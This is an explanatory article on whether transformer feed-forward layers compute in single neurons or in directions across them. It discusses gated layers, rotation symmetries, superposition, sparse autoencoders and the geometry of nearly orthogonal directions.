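# Do transformer feed-forward layers compute in single neurons or in directions spread across them?

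## Neurons, directions and the three claims at issue

Nearly all current large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers to predict the next token. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, followed by a feed-forward layer, often called the MLP, which processes each position separately. The feed-forward layer contains thousands of small units called neurons.

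Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse engineer such networks. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares this to reverse engineering a compiled computer program. A computer's memory has too many possible states to check one by one, but people can understand a program by dividing the memory into variables and working out what each one represents. A network's internal values need to be divided up in the same way, and the two obvious candidates for the variables are single neurons and directions. A direction is a fixed mixture of many neurons' activity, in the way that north-east is a fixed mixture of north and east. If the meaning lies in these mixtures, a researcher who studies neurons one by one has the right values but has divided them into the wrong variables.

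### The feed-forward layer as a sum over neurons

Between its layers the model keeps one running vector for each token, the residual stream, and every block adds its output to that vector. Call the (rescaled) copy that enters a feed-forward layer $x$. In the plain form of the layer, neuron $i$ has a read vector $r_i$, as long as $x$, and the dot product $r_i \cdot x$ measures how far $x$ points along it. A nonlinear function $f$ then acts on that one number. The simplest choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is the neuron's activation $a_i$, and it sets how much of the neuron's write vector $w_i$ goes into the output:

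$$\mathrm{FF}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i\,w_i,\qquad a_i=f(r_i\cdot x)$$

The formula leaves out the bias terms, which many recent models lack. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, derive it by regrouping the usual product of two matrices, so it is otherwise exact. The names "read" and "write" follow Kearney's (2023) MIT master's thesis, *Understanding Concept Representations and their Transformations in Transformer Models*. In two older open models, GPT-2 Medium and GPT-J, Kearney found neurons whose write vector points almost opposite to their read vector. Such a neuron subtracts what it detects from the residual stream. In other neurons the two vectors line up, and the neuron strengthens what was already there.

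Current models mostly use a gated layer. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, gave each neuron a second read vector, the gate $g_i$, and multiplied the two readings together. In the variant called SwiGLU:

$$a_i=\mathrm{SiLU}(g_i\cdot x)\,(r_i\cdot x),\qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

SiLU stays near zero for very negative $z$ and near $z$ itself for large positive $z$. If $r_i \cdot x = 3$, a gate reading of 2 gives an activation of about $1.76 \times 3 = 5.3$, and a gate reading of −4 gives about −0.2. With the gate at 2 and $r_i \cdot x = -3$, the activation is −5.3, so a gated neuron can add a large positive or negative multiple of its write vector, whereas a ReLU neuron can add only positive multiples. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) groups the gate and the linear input vector together as the neuron's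 "reading weights". The layer's output is still a sum of write vectors, one per neuron, each multiplied by that neuron's activation.

The extra matrix adds parameters, so Shazeer cut the number of neurons from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the comparison fair. The prediction error on held-out text (log-perplexity) still fell, from 1.677 with ReLU to 1.636 with SwiGLU. Shazeer attributed the improvement to "divine benevolence" and gave no other explanation. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists the PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen families among SwiGLU's adopters, and *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) uses it in all its test models.

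*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, a residual stream of 4,096 numbers and feed-forward layers 14,336 neurons wide. The model therefore has 458,752 feed-forward neurons. Each has two read vectors and a write vector, 12,288 weights in all, so the feed-forward layers hold about 5.6 billion of the model's roughly eight billion parameters.

### The key-value reading

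In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) tested an interpretation that the sum over neurons suggests. They treated each read vector as a key that detects some pattern in the preceding text, and the matching write vector as a value that raises the probability of the tokens likely to come next. Their model was small by present standards, with 16 layers of 4,096 ReLU neurons each, and was trained on Wikipedia articles.

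To test the keys, they sampled 160 neurons, ten from each layer, and retrieved the 25 training passages that activated each one most. Graduate students then looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. In the lower layers the patterns were mostly superficial, such as passages ending in the word "substitutes". From the tenth layer up, the passages more often shared a topic, such as television shows.

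The evidence for the values was weaker. Geva and colleagues converted each write vector into a ranking of the vocabulary and checked whether the top-ranked token was the one that followed the passage that activated the neuron most strongly. This almost never happened in the lower layers. The rate rose to 3.5% in the upper layers, far above the 0.0004% expected by chance but still a small minority of neurons.

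These figures only partly support reading a model neuron by neuron. People could recognise what activated a neuron, but they usually recognised several things, and only among its strongest activations. The students also did not see passages selected by random mixtures of neurons, so the figure of 3.6 has no baseline for comparison. Moreover, neurons produced the layer's output jointly. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction was not the top prediction of any single neuron in it.

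### Three places in the model

Papers on this subject measure three different vectors, and it matters a good deal which one.

The hidden activations $a_1, \dots, a_m$ are taken after the nonlinearity and before the output matrix. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 of them per token in each layer. Ferrando and colleagues reserve the word "neuron" for these activations. The layer's output is a vector of 4,096 numbers, each a sum of contributions from all 14,336 neurons. Because the output matrix maps 14,336 dimensions to 4,096, at least 10,240 dimensions of the hidden activations have no effect on the output. The residual stream also has 4,096 coordinates, but it accumulates the outputs of every attention block and feed-forward layer so far. In theory its coordinates have no special status, but *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, a paper from Anthropic, starts from the finding that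 they do in trained models.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, show that treating a layer's output coordinates as its neurons can greatly change the result. Earlier work that compared neurons with learned features had done this, so any evidence it found against "neurons" does not count against the hidden activations. On a test of subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, the set of units needed to carry the behaviour was about 100 times larger when Arora and colleagues picked it from output coordinates than from hidden activations.

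### Features, superposition and circuits

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and uses, such as the subject being plural or the text being in Korean. This definition is loose, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three alternatives in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, but this would make "cat plus car" as much a feature as "cat". The second includes only properties that people understand, which would exclude any that a model has discovered and people have not. They tentatively chose the third, which defines features as properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and acknowledged that it is slightly circular.

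Most researchers assume that a feature corresponds to a direction, meaning a unit vector in one of the activation spaces just described. The feature is present to the degree that the activations point in that direction. Each neuron's axis is one of infinitely many such directions.

A polysemantic neuron responds to several apparently unrelated properties. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. The features interfere little with each other as long as few are active at once.

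A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding such directions. It is a second network, trained separately on the first one's activations, that rewrites an activation vector $a$ as a short combination of entries from a large dictionary:

$$a \approx b+\sum_j s_j(a)\,d_j$$

Each $d_j$ is a learned direction, $b$ is a constant vector, and training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total size of the coefficients $s_j$, so that most of them are zero for any given input. Bricken and colleagues built dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries for a layer of 512 neurons. The SAE's sum is approximate, whereas the sum over neurons is exact, and the part that an SAE fails to reconstruct complicates any account built on it. Researchers also dispute how much easier the dictionary entries are to interpret than the original neurons. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable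 as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports only a small difference.

A circuit is a small subset of a model's units, with the connections between them, that accounts for one behaviour. Researchers usually test a circuit by measuring its faithfulness, which is how much of the behaviour survives when they ablate everything outside the circuit, for example by fixing each unit at its average activation. Suppose the full model, given "The parents", scores "are" 4 points above "is", and the gap is zero once every unit is ablated. If the circuit on its own yields a gap of 3.6, its faithfulness is 3.6/4, or 0.9.

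### Three separate claims

"The neuron is the right unit" can mean at least three things. The architectural claim is that the neuron axes are privileged, because the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately and rotating the axes would therefore change what the layer computes. The representational claim is that single neurons represent single features. The computational claim is that the shortest faithful description of what the layer does is in terms of neurons, regardless of what those neurons represent.

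A layer of two ReLU neurons is enough to distinguish the first two claims. The layer receives three kinds of input, one at a time. The last column of the table shows the result of rotating the axes by 45 degrees, applying the ReLU, and rotating the axes back.

| Input | Before the ReLU | Activations | With the ReLU on turned axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural subject | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Korean text | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
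| HTTP request | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) |

Rotating the axes removes the response to Korean text, so the architectural claim holds. The representational claim fails because the first neuron is active for both plural subjects and Korean, and the second for both plural subjects and HTTP requests. "Plural subject" lies along the diagonal between them. Later neurons can still recover all three properties: $a_1 + a_2 - 1$ is positive only for a plural subject, $a_1 - a_2$ only for Korean and $a_2 - a_1$ only for an HTTP request. This is an example of superposition, with three features in two dimensions. Elhage and colleagues argue that a privileged basis encourages features to align with neurons but does not guarantee that they will. They also hold that asking whether a neuron is interpretable makes sense only where the basis is privileged, which makes the architectural claim a precondition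 of the representational one.

A neuron can mix features even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues describe a model with a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, A to D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but is left with three equally likely tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If it fires for both A and B, two equally likely tokens always remain, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$. Training on next-token prediction therefore favours the neuron that mixes two features. Looking for directions instead of neurons would not separate them, because a single neuron has only one direction.

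The computational claim can still be true despite all this. In the two-neuron layer, $a_1 w_1 + a_2 w_2$ is a complete description with two terms, while a description by features needs three directions and a rule for telling them apart. The description by neurons is shorter, even though the best available label for the first neuron is "plural subject or Korean text". Which description is shorter depends on what it has to cover. Describing only plural subjects takes both neurons but just one diagonal direction, and most experiments on real models look at one behaviour at a time.

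Arora and colleagues ran that kind of experiment on Llama 3.1 8B. About 200 neurons, counting a neuron separately at each token position, were enough for near-perfect faithfulness on subject-verb agreement. The task required a similar number of SAE features, so neurons did about as well as features on this narrow grammatical task. The results on interpretability were weaker. When the chat version of the model answered a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the tracing method returned 257 neurons. The researchers picked out by hand 23 whose automatic descriptions were particularly meaningful, and they concede that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

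## The case for neurons as the units of computation

A feed-forward layer consists of matrix multiplications and a nonlinearity. Matrix multiplication has no preferred directions, but the nonlinearity acts separately on each entry of the hidden vector, that is, on each neuron. Anything the layer can do that a single matrix could not therefore happens inside individual neurons. A direction that mixes a thousand neurons may be a good summary of what the layer contains, but no nonlinear operation in the layer acts on that direction as a whole.

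### Why the hidden space cannot be rotated

Take a layer with no nonlinearity. Stack the read vectors as the rows of a matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ and the write vectors as the columns of $W_{\text{out}}$, so that the output is $W_{\text{out}}W_{\text{in}}x$. Now choose any rotation $R$ of the hidden space, multiply the first matrix by $R$, and multiply the second by its inverse:

$$W_{\text{out}}R^{-1}\,R\,W_{\text{in}}\,x = W_{\text{out}}W_{\text{in}}\,x$$

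This changes the hidden activations without changing the outputs. Someone studying the new layer would find different "neurons" doing the same job, and could not tell from the layer's behaviour which set was the real one. Elhage and colleagues make the same point about word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words. Multiplying all the embeddings by a random invertible matrix, and the weights that follow by its inverse, gives an identical model.

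With a nonlinearity $f$ between the matrices, the output becomes $W_{\text{out}}R^{-1}f(R\,W_{\text{in}}x)$. The two rotations now cancel only if $f(Rh)=R f(h)$ for every hidden vector $h$, and for a function that acts on each coordinate separately this generally fails. Let $f$ be the ReLU, let $h=(1,-1)$, and turn it 45 degrees anticlockwise:

$$R=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

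$$\mathrm{ReLU}(Rh)=\mathrm{ReLU}(\sqrt2,\,0)=(\sqrt2,\,0)$$

$$R\,\mathrm{ReLU}(h)=R\,(1,0)\approx(0.71,\,0.71)$$

(The table in the previous section turned the axes anticlockwise, which amounts to turning the vector clockwise. That is why the same input came out as zero there.)

If the first neuron's write vector is nonzero, no output matrix can restore the original layer's outputs after the rotation. A second input, $(-1,-2)$, shows why. It becomes $(0.71,-2.12)$ after the rotation and $(0.71,0)$ after the ReLU, which is exactly half of the $(\sqrt2,0)$ that came from the first input, $(1,-1)$. Any output matrix must therefore give the second input half the output it gives the first. But the original layer outputs the first neuron's write vector for $(1,-1)$ and zero for $(-1,-2)$.

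In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) ask which invertible matrices $A$, applied before the nonlinearity $f$, can be matched by some matrix $B$ applied after it, so that $f(Ah)=Bf(h)$ for all $h$. A ReLU layer's response changes slope only where some neuron's input crosses zero, so $A$ must map that set of boundaries onto itself. This means $A$ can swap and stretch the axes but not tilt them. Godfrey and colleagues also prove a kind of converse, that if every permitted matrix maps a finite set of half-lines from the origin onto itself, then all of those half-lines lie along neuron axes. The axes can therefore be recovered from the symmetries without knowing which coordinates the designer used.

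They checked the algebra on a five-layer image classifier with about 87% accuracy. They transformed the incoming weights of one layer, froze the network up to that point, and retrained the rest for 50 epochs. Even after this retraining, the network lost significantly more accuracy from a random rotation than from a random reordering and positive rescaling of the channels, which the theory permits.

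The nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately, which distinguishes the neuron axes from other directions. A function that rescaled the whole vector according to its length would commute with every rotation and leave no axis special. *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (2026) is about such functions, which standard transformers do not use.

### The freedom that remains

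Some changes to the hidden layer still leave its output the same, and the nonlinearity determines which ones. The table lists the changes that preserve the output for any weights.

| Nonlinearity | Permitted change | Change that cancels it |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any invertible matrix, including every rotation | The inverse, in the output matrix |
| GELU | Reordering the neurons | The same reordering of the write vectors |
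| ReLU | Reordering; multiplying a read vector (and its bias) by a positive number | The same reordering; dividing the write vector by that number |
| SwiGLU | Reordering; multiplying the ungated read vector $r_i$ by any number except zero | The same reordering; dividing $w_i$ by that number |

GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU that multiplies its input $z$ by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. It gives 0.84 for an input of 1 and 1.95 for an input of 2. If a GELU neuron's input is 1, doubling its read vector and halving its write vector would change its contribution from 0.84 to 0.98 times the original write vector. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) states that, for GELU and SiLU, scaling the input by a factor scales the output by the same factor only when that factor is 1. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) likewise allows only permutations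 for GELU layers, but a broader group of transformations for ReLU layers.

In a SwiGLU layer, the ungated reading $r_i\cdot x$ is a plain multiplier, so a change in the scale or sign of $r_i$ can be cancelled by an inverse change in the write vector $w_i$. For the neuron from the first section, with a gate reading of 2, $r_i\cdot x=3$ and an activation of 5.3, multiplying $r_i$ by −2 and $w_i$ by −½ changes the activation to −10.6 but leaves the contribution to the output the same. Scaling the gate vector $g_i$ does not cancel in this way. Doubling $g_i$ and halving $w_i$ would change the neuron's contribution from 5.3 to 5.9 times the original $w_i$. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) proves the result for the ungated branch, and *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) explains why it does not extend to the gate.

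These remaining symmetries don't weaken the case for neurons, but they do call for care in describing one. A neuron's number in the list is arbitrary. In a ReLU or gated layer, so is the size of its activation, unless one also takes account of the length of the write vector. In a gated layer, the sign is arbitrary too. "Neuron 4,140 fires positively on plurals" could become "neuron 12 fires negatively on plurals" in a model that behaves identically. Every permitted change still maps neuron axes to neuron axes. If a hidden layer as wide as one in Llama 3.1 8B were linear, it could be rotated without changing the model's behavior, and those rotations would have about 103 million free parameters, whereas SwiGLU allows only reordering and 14,336 scale factors, one per neuron.

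Li and Shen (2026) show in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* that one can rotate a transformer's entire residual stream without changing what the model computes, once the learned scale factors of the normalisation steps are folded into the neighbouring matrices. Each neuron's read vectors rotate with the stream, so their dot products with it stay the same, and so do the hidden activations. The value of the residual stream's 200th coordinate therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of axes, while a neuron's activation on a given input does not.

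In neuron coordinates, the nonlinear step in a plain layer consists of thousands of separate functions, each with one input and one output. In a gated layer, each function takes two inputs. In randomly rotated coordinates, every output of the same step depends on all the inputs. For ReLU and GELU, the only coordinate changes that avoid this are reordering and rescaling the neuron axes. Anyone who describes the layer in other directions must therefore still use the neurons for the nonlinear step, or approximate them.

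### Privileged axes and aligned features

Neurons can be privileged axes without being meaningful ones. To argue that they are also meaningful, Olah compares networks to computer programs. Most bytes in a computer's memory hold a single thing. The bits of each number could be scattered across unrelated bytes, but processors have instructions that act on bytes, so scattered data would be awkward to use. Olah suggests that activation functions play the same role in a network. They act on neurons, which makes it useful for a single neuron to represent a feature.

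The worked rotation shows how aligning features with neurons could be useful. Suppose the two coordinates of $h=(1,-1)$ are the strengths of two independent features, and the layer has to keep positive strengths and set negative ones to zero. If each feature has its own neuron, applying a ReLU to each neuron gives the correct result, $(1,0)$. If the features lie along the diagonals instead, the neurons' inputs are $(\sqrt2,0)$. The ReLU leaves these unchanged, so rotating back gives $(1,-1)$, with the unwanted feature still present. A layer could remove it by using more neurons, but the aligned arrangement needs only one per feature.

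That incentive is real, and there is some evidence that it has an effect. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) found that activations cluster around whichever axes an activation function singles out, even when these are not the usual ones. But the analogy with computer memory also gives reasons for doubt. Olah notes that simple memory layouts exist partly because programmers find them easier to think about, which is not a reason that applies to gradient descent. Programmers who are short of memory also pack unrelated data together, for example by storing eight yes-or-no flags in one byte, and a network with more features than neurons has a similar shortage. Olah himself says that many neurons are polysemantic and that the features in them are probably not best understood one neuron at a time.

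Elhage and colleagues claim only that there is an incentive for features to align with neurons, since superposition pushes features away from them, and the mathematics cannot guarantee alignment. The symmetry argument establishes that rotating a given layer would change its function, which is also true of a layer with features along diagonals, such as the two-neuron layer in the previous section. So if rotating a network breaks it, as happened with Godfrey and colleagues' classifier, we can conclude that its axes are privileged, but not that its features align with them.

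In an experiment that bears more directly on the question, Godfrey and colleagues used a small "stitching" layer to join the early layers of one trained image classifier to the late layers of another, trained from a different random start. If both networks had learned the same features and had given each one a neuron, the stitch would only need to reorder and rescale the neurons. When the stitch was restricted to reordering and rescaling, the combined network lost less than about 10% in accuracy at most layers, though an unrestricted linear stitch still did noticeably better. The neurons of the two networks therefore corresponded quite well, but some of what the second network needed was available only as mixtures of the first network's neurons. These were small convolutional networks, and the correspondence may be stronger or weaker in language models. Godfrey and colleagues present their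 theorem as a potential justification for studying single neurons, and it supports little more than that.

Alignment also comes in degrees. Elhage and colleagues call a representation basis-aligned if every feature lies on a single neuron, and partially basis-aligned if every feature involves only a few. Partial alignment may be enough for practical interpretability research, since a feature spread over five neurons is merely inconvenient to study, while one spread over five thousand is a good reason to look for other units.

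### Exact units against learned dictionaries

A researcher can accept that some neurons are mixed and still prefer them to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for practical reasons, as Arora and colleagues argue. Neurons come with the model, but SAEs have to be trained, and they are large. The dictionaries Arora and colleagues used for comparison had 32,768 entries, eight times the width of Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream. Each entry needs one vector to detect it and another to write it back, both 4,096 numbers long. One such dictionary for each of the model's 32 layers comes to about 8.6 billion weights, slightly more than the model itself has. SAEs are also harder to use for following a model through training, since a dictionary fitted to one checkpoint may not suit the next, whereas a given neuron is the same unit throughout, even if its role changes.

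Neurons can be used without extra training, but labelling them may require it. Arora and colleagues used a database from *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, for which Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a language model to describe every neuron in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. For each neuron, the method generated 20 candidate descriptions and kept the one that best predicted the neuron's activations. The descriptions vary in quality. For example, the one for the positive side of neuron 4,140 in layer 17 begins "words indicating qualities or categories", but when Arora and colleagues looked at the examples themselves, they found that it fires on plural nouns in several languages. SAE entries also need labels, so this does not favour dictionaries.

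The second advantage is that neurons represent the layer's activations exactly, so circuits built from them have no error term. An SAE leaves a reconstruction error, which is a vector with no interpretation. Omitting the error means studying a slightly different model, but including it means that part of the model's behaviour runs through something nobody can read. When Arora and colleagues built circuits from SAE features, they followed the usual practice and included the error as a separate node.

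SAE researchers can fairly reply that zero reconstruction error does not by itself favour neurons. A randomly rotated set of axes also reproduces the activations perfectly without training, and nobody proposes it as a way to understand a model. Exactness supports neurons only together with the symmetry argument, which gives a reason to prefer their axes to the rotated ones. An SAE dictionary accepts some error in return for entries that people can hopefully interpret, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much more interpretable the entries are than neurons.

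The other complaint, from Arora and colleagues, is that splitting and absorption make learned features polysemantic.

In feature splitting, one entry in a small dictionary becomes several in a larger one. Bricken and colleagues found an example in their small language model. Their 512-entry dictionary had a single entry for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. Their 4,096-entry dictionary had three, including one that mostly responded to digits and another that mostly responded to letters. So the number of units in an explanation depends on the dictionary size the researcher chose, and it is hard to say which number is correct.

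Bricken and colleagues did not consider this splitting a defect. On their account, features come in clusters of similar directions, and a larger dictionary separates features that a smaller one merges. Base64 digits and letters are different things, for example, and a model has reason to treat them differently when it predicts the next character. This seems a good answer to the charge that splitting is an error. It answers the charge of arbitrariness less well, because it gives up the idea that a dictionary recovers a single definitive list of the model's features. But the number of neurons is also someone's choice, and Shazeer cut it by a third to keep a comparison fair.

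Absorption is the more serious fault, because it makes an entry with a sensible label wrong in a way that is hard to notice. Arora and colleagues take it from work by Chanin and colleagues, and it follows from the penalty on the coefficients. Suppose the direction $p$ stands for "plural noun", and a second direction $c$, at right angles to $p$, stands for "the word *parents*". Every time the word occurs, both are present, and the activation vector is $p+c$. There are two dictionaries that reconstruct it perfectly:

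| Dictionary entries | Coefficients on "parents" | Total penalised |
|---|---|---|
| $p$ and $c$ | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| $p$ and $(p+c)/\sqrt2$ | 0 and $\sqrt2$ | 1.41 |

Training prefers the second because it has the smaller penalty. The specific entry has now absorbed the general one, so the entry for "parents" carries both properties, and the entry for plural nouns responds to "dogs" and "cars" but not to "parents". Someone who traced how the model chooses "are" after "The parents" would find the plural entry inactive and might conclude that the model had not used grammatical number. A neuron can also be misleading, but not because of a penalty the researcher added.

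SAE researchers have mostly responded to this problem by building better dictionaries. In one design, the Matryoshka SAE, the first few entries must reconstruct the activations by themselves, as must each larger group that contains them, up to the full dictionary. If the plural entry is in the first group and the one for "parents" is not, the plural entry has to respond to "parents" to keep the first group's error down. This removes the reason for absorption in cases like the one in the table. However, it also requires choosing how large to make the groups, and a feature can only benefit if it lands in an early one.

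A broader reply is that researchers turned to dictionaries because neurons had already disappointed them. A neuron that responds to Korean text, HTTP requests and academic citations carries more than two properties at once, and the architecture limits the number of neurons, whereas a dictionary can be as large as the available compute allows. Arora and colleagues would presumably accept the first half of this, but they object that without the hidden activations as a baseline, nobody knows how much the dictionaries add. They think it prudent to exhaust the neuron basis first, until people better understand what the true features are like, and they ask researchers who introduce new dictionary methods to report how neurons do on the same task. This modest request would be reasonable even if dictionaries turned out to perform better. Some of the infrastructure for these comparisons is appearing.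 *The Residual Stream*, the blog of the interpretability site Neuronpedia, lists a release covering 8.6 million neurons from nine models.

### A conjecture about newer architectures

Neurons may work better than their reputation suggests, possibly because that reputation comes from older models. Arora and colleagues conjecture that changes in architecture have been selecting for sparse neurons, because sparsity is desirable in a feed-forward layer. They suggest that gated layers may have let models represent more features without giving up sparsity. Their other example is mixture-of-experts layers, which enforce sparsity directly by replacing one large feed-forward layer with many smaller ones (the experts) and sending each token to only a few of them.

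Arora and colleagues do not spell out a mechanism for gated layers, but one possibility is that gating makes neurons more selective. A ReLU neuron responds to anything that lines up well enough with its one read vector. A gated neuron gives a large activation only when its gate reading is high and its other reading is far from zero, so it can respond strongly to a combination, such as a plural noun that is also the subject, and only weakly to either property alone. A more selective neuron would take part in fewer behaviours. However, SiLU outputs exactly zero only when its input is zero. The neuron with a gate reading of −4 in the first section still had an activation of −0.2, where a ReLU gate would have given zero. If sparse means that most activations are exactly zero, swapping ReLU for SwiGLU makes a layer less sparse. Arora and colleagues need sparse to mean that few neurons matter much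 to any one behaviour, and it is not obvious that gating helps with that. Packing in more features could even make individual neurons more mixed.

The case is stronger for mixture-of-experts layers, because a neuron in an expert that isn't selected for a token contributes exactly nothing to that token. The symmetry argument is also stronger. Swapping neurons within an expert leaves the layer's output unchanged, but moving one to a different expert would change which tokens it acts on, so the architecture singles out groups of neurons as well as individual axes. However, routing cannot make the neurons inside a selected expert sparse, and an expert may contain thousands of them.

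The evidence so far does not test the effect of gating or of experts. Arora and colleagues ran their agreement experiments on Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Google's Gemma 2, all with gated layers and no experts. Because they had no ungated model for comparison, their results don't show whether gating made neurons sparser, gating made no difference, or neurons were always this sparse in models where researchers measured the wrong vector. Distinguishing these possibilities would require pairs of models trained on the same data, one with the gate and one without, with neurons counted the same way in both.

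## What high-dimensional geometry does and does not show

The hidden activation vector of a feed-forward layer in Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 coordinates. Directions in a space this large behave in ways that are hard to picture, and researchers cite this behaviour to argue both for and against single neurons as the units of computation. The calculations are short, and most of the disagreement comes from the assumptions people add to them.

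### How much a random direction overlaps a neuron

If a unit vector $u$ in $n$ dimensions is equally likely to point in any direction, each of its squared coordinates averages $1/n$, because they sum to 1 and all the axes are equivalent. The typical size of a coordinate is therefore $1/\sqrt n$, which is 0.008 for $n=14{,}336$. Each coordinate is also the cosine of the angle between $u$ and the corresponding neuron's axis, so a random direction is typically within about half a degree of perpendicular to a given neuron's axis.

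Two random directions overlap just as little. Rotating the space until one of them lies along an axis changes no angles and leaves the other random, so the cosine between them is one of the other's coordinates. In *Reading and Writing with Projections*, McCormick drew two random vectors of 4,096 numbers and got a cosine of −0.017. The formula gives a typical size of 0.016.

When $n$ is large, the coordinates of a random unit vector $u$ in $n$ dimensions behave almost exactly like independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $1/\sqrt n$. With 14,336 neurons, the largest coordinate is usually about 4.1 standard deviations from zero, or about 0.034. The best-matching neuron therefore accounts for only about 0.1% of the vector's squared length.

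How many neurons does it take to hold half of the squared length? The coordinates more than $t$ standard deviations from zero hold this share of it:

$$2\,\big[\,t\,\varphi(t)+1-\Phi(t)\,\big]$$

Here $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve and $\Phi(t)$ is the probability of a draw below $t$. The share reaches one half at $t\approx1.54$, and about 12% of draws, or some 1,780 neurons, lie beyond that point. If a feature lay along a random direction, a researcher checking neurons one at a time would almost certainly miss it, but a weighted sum of all the neurons would recover it.

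### How many directions fit

At most $n$ vectors can be exactly orthogonal in $n$ dimensions, but far more fit if one tolerates small overlaps. The usual proof picks vectors at random and shows that they probably work. In the version given by *Attention under Bounded Key-Query Similarity* (2026), a coin flip sets each coordinate to either $+1/\sqrt n$ or $-1/\sqrt n$. The dot product of two such vectors is a sum of $n$ terms, each $+1/n$ or $-1/n$, which mostly cancel. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far such sums stray from their average, gives

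$$P\big(|u\cdot v|>\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-n\varepsilon^2/2}$$

Among $M$ vectors there are $M(M-1)/2$ pairs. The chance that at least one pair overlaps by more than $\varepsilon$ is no greater than the sum of the chances for each pair, which is less than $M^2e^{-n\varepsilon^2/2}$. If that quantity is at most 1, some choice of vectors must succeed, so a set with every overlap within $\varepsilon$ exists whenever

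$$M\le e^{n\varepsilon^2/4}$$

For $n=4{,}096$, the width of Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream, this guarantees about 28,000 directions at $\varepsilon=0.1$ and about $6\times10^{17}$ at $\varepsilon=0.2$. *Attention under Bounded Key-Query Similarity* gives a more conservative bound, under which a random draw fails with probability at most $1/(8M)$. This bound guarantees only about 460 directions at $\varepsilon=0.1$, but the first random draw can be expected to find them.

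*The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) uses the same coin-flip vectors to give each of $N$ tokens its own embedding. One coordinate per token would take $N$ dimensions, but with almost orthogonal vectors the number of dimensions grows only with the logarithm of $N$. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma leads to the same result. It shows that a suitable map can take a set of points into far fewer dimensions while nearly preserving the distances between them. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) gives the example of megapixel images, each a vector with a million coordinates, which such a map takes into about 7,000 dimensions. Applied to exactly orthogonal vectors, the map produces nearly orthogonal ones.

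The packing formula is easy to misuse because it gives a lower bound on the number of nearly orthogonal directions, not a maximum. At $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $n=4{,}096$ the bound is only 13 directions, though the 4,096 coordinate axes are already exactly orthogonal. For the same $n$, the bound exceeds the number of axes only when $\varepsilon$ is above about 0.09.

The formula also concerns the worst pair in the set, which can be far from typical. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests sparse autoencoders on synthetic data, averages each feature's largest absolute cosine with any other feature. For 32,000 random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, a typical pair has an absolute cosine of 0.016, this average would be about 0.067, and the worst pair reaches about 0.095. A reported "degree of near-orthogonality" could refer to any of these three measures.

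### Interference between active features

Suppose a model stores each feature as a random direction, and reads feature $j$ by taking the dot product of the activation vector with $u_j$. If feature $j$ and $k$ others are all active at strength 1, the reading is

$$u_j\cdot\Big(u_j+\sum_{i=1}^{k}u_i\Big)=1+\sum_{i=1}^{k}u_i\cdot u_j$$

Each term in the last sum has a typical size of $1/\sqrt n$ and is as likely to be negative as positive. The variances add up to $k/n$, so the error has a typical size of $\sqrt{k/n}$. With 100 other features active in 4,096 dimensions, the typical error is about 0.16, compared with a signal of 1.

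Stored values interfere with each other much more in low dimensions. McCormick stored three speaker settings (bass 0.8, volume 0.5 and treble 0.4) along three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and read back 0.35, −0.1 and −0.25.

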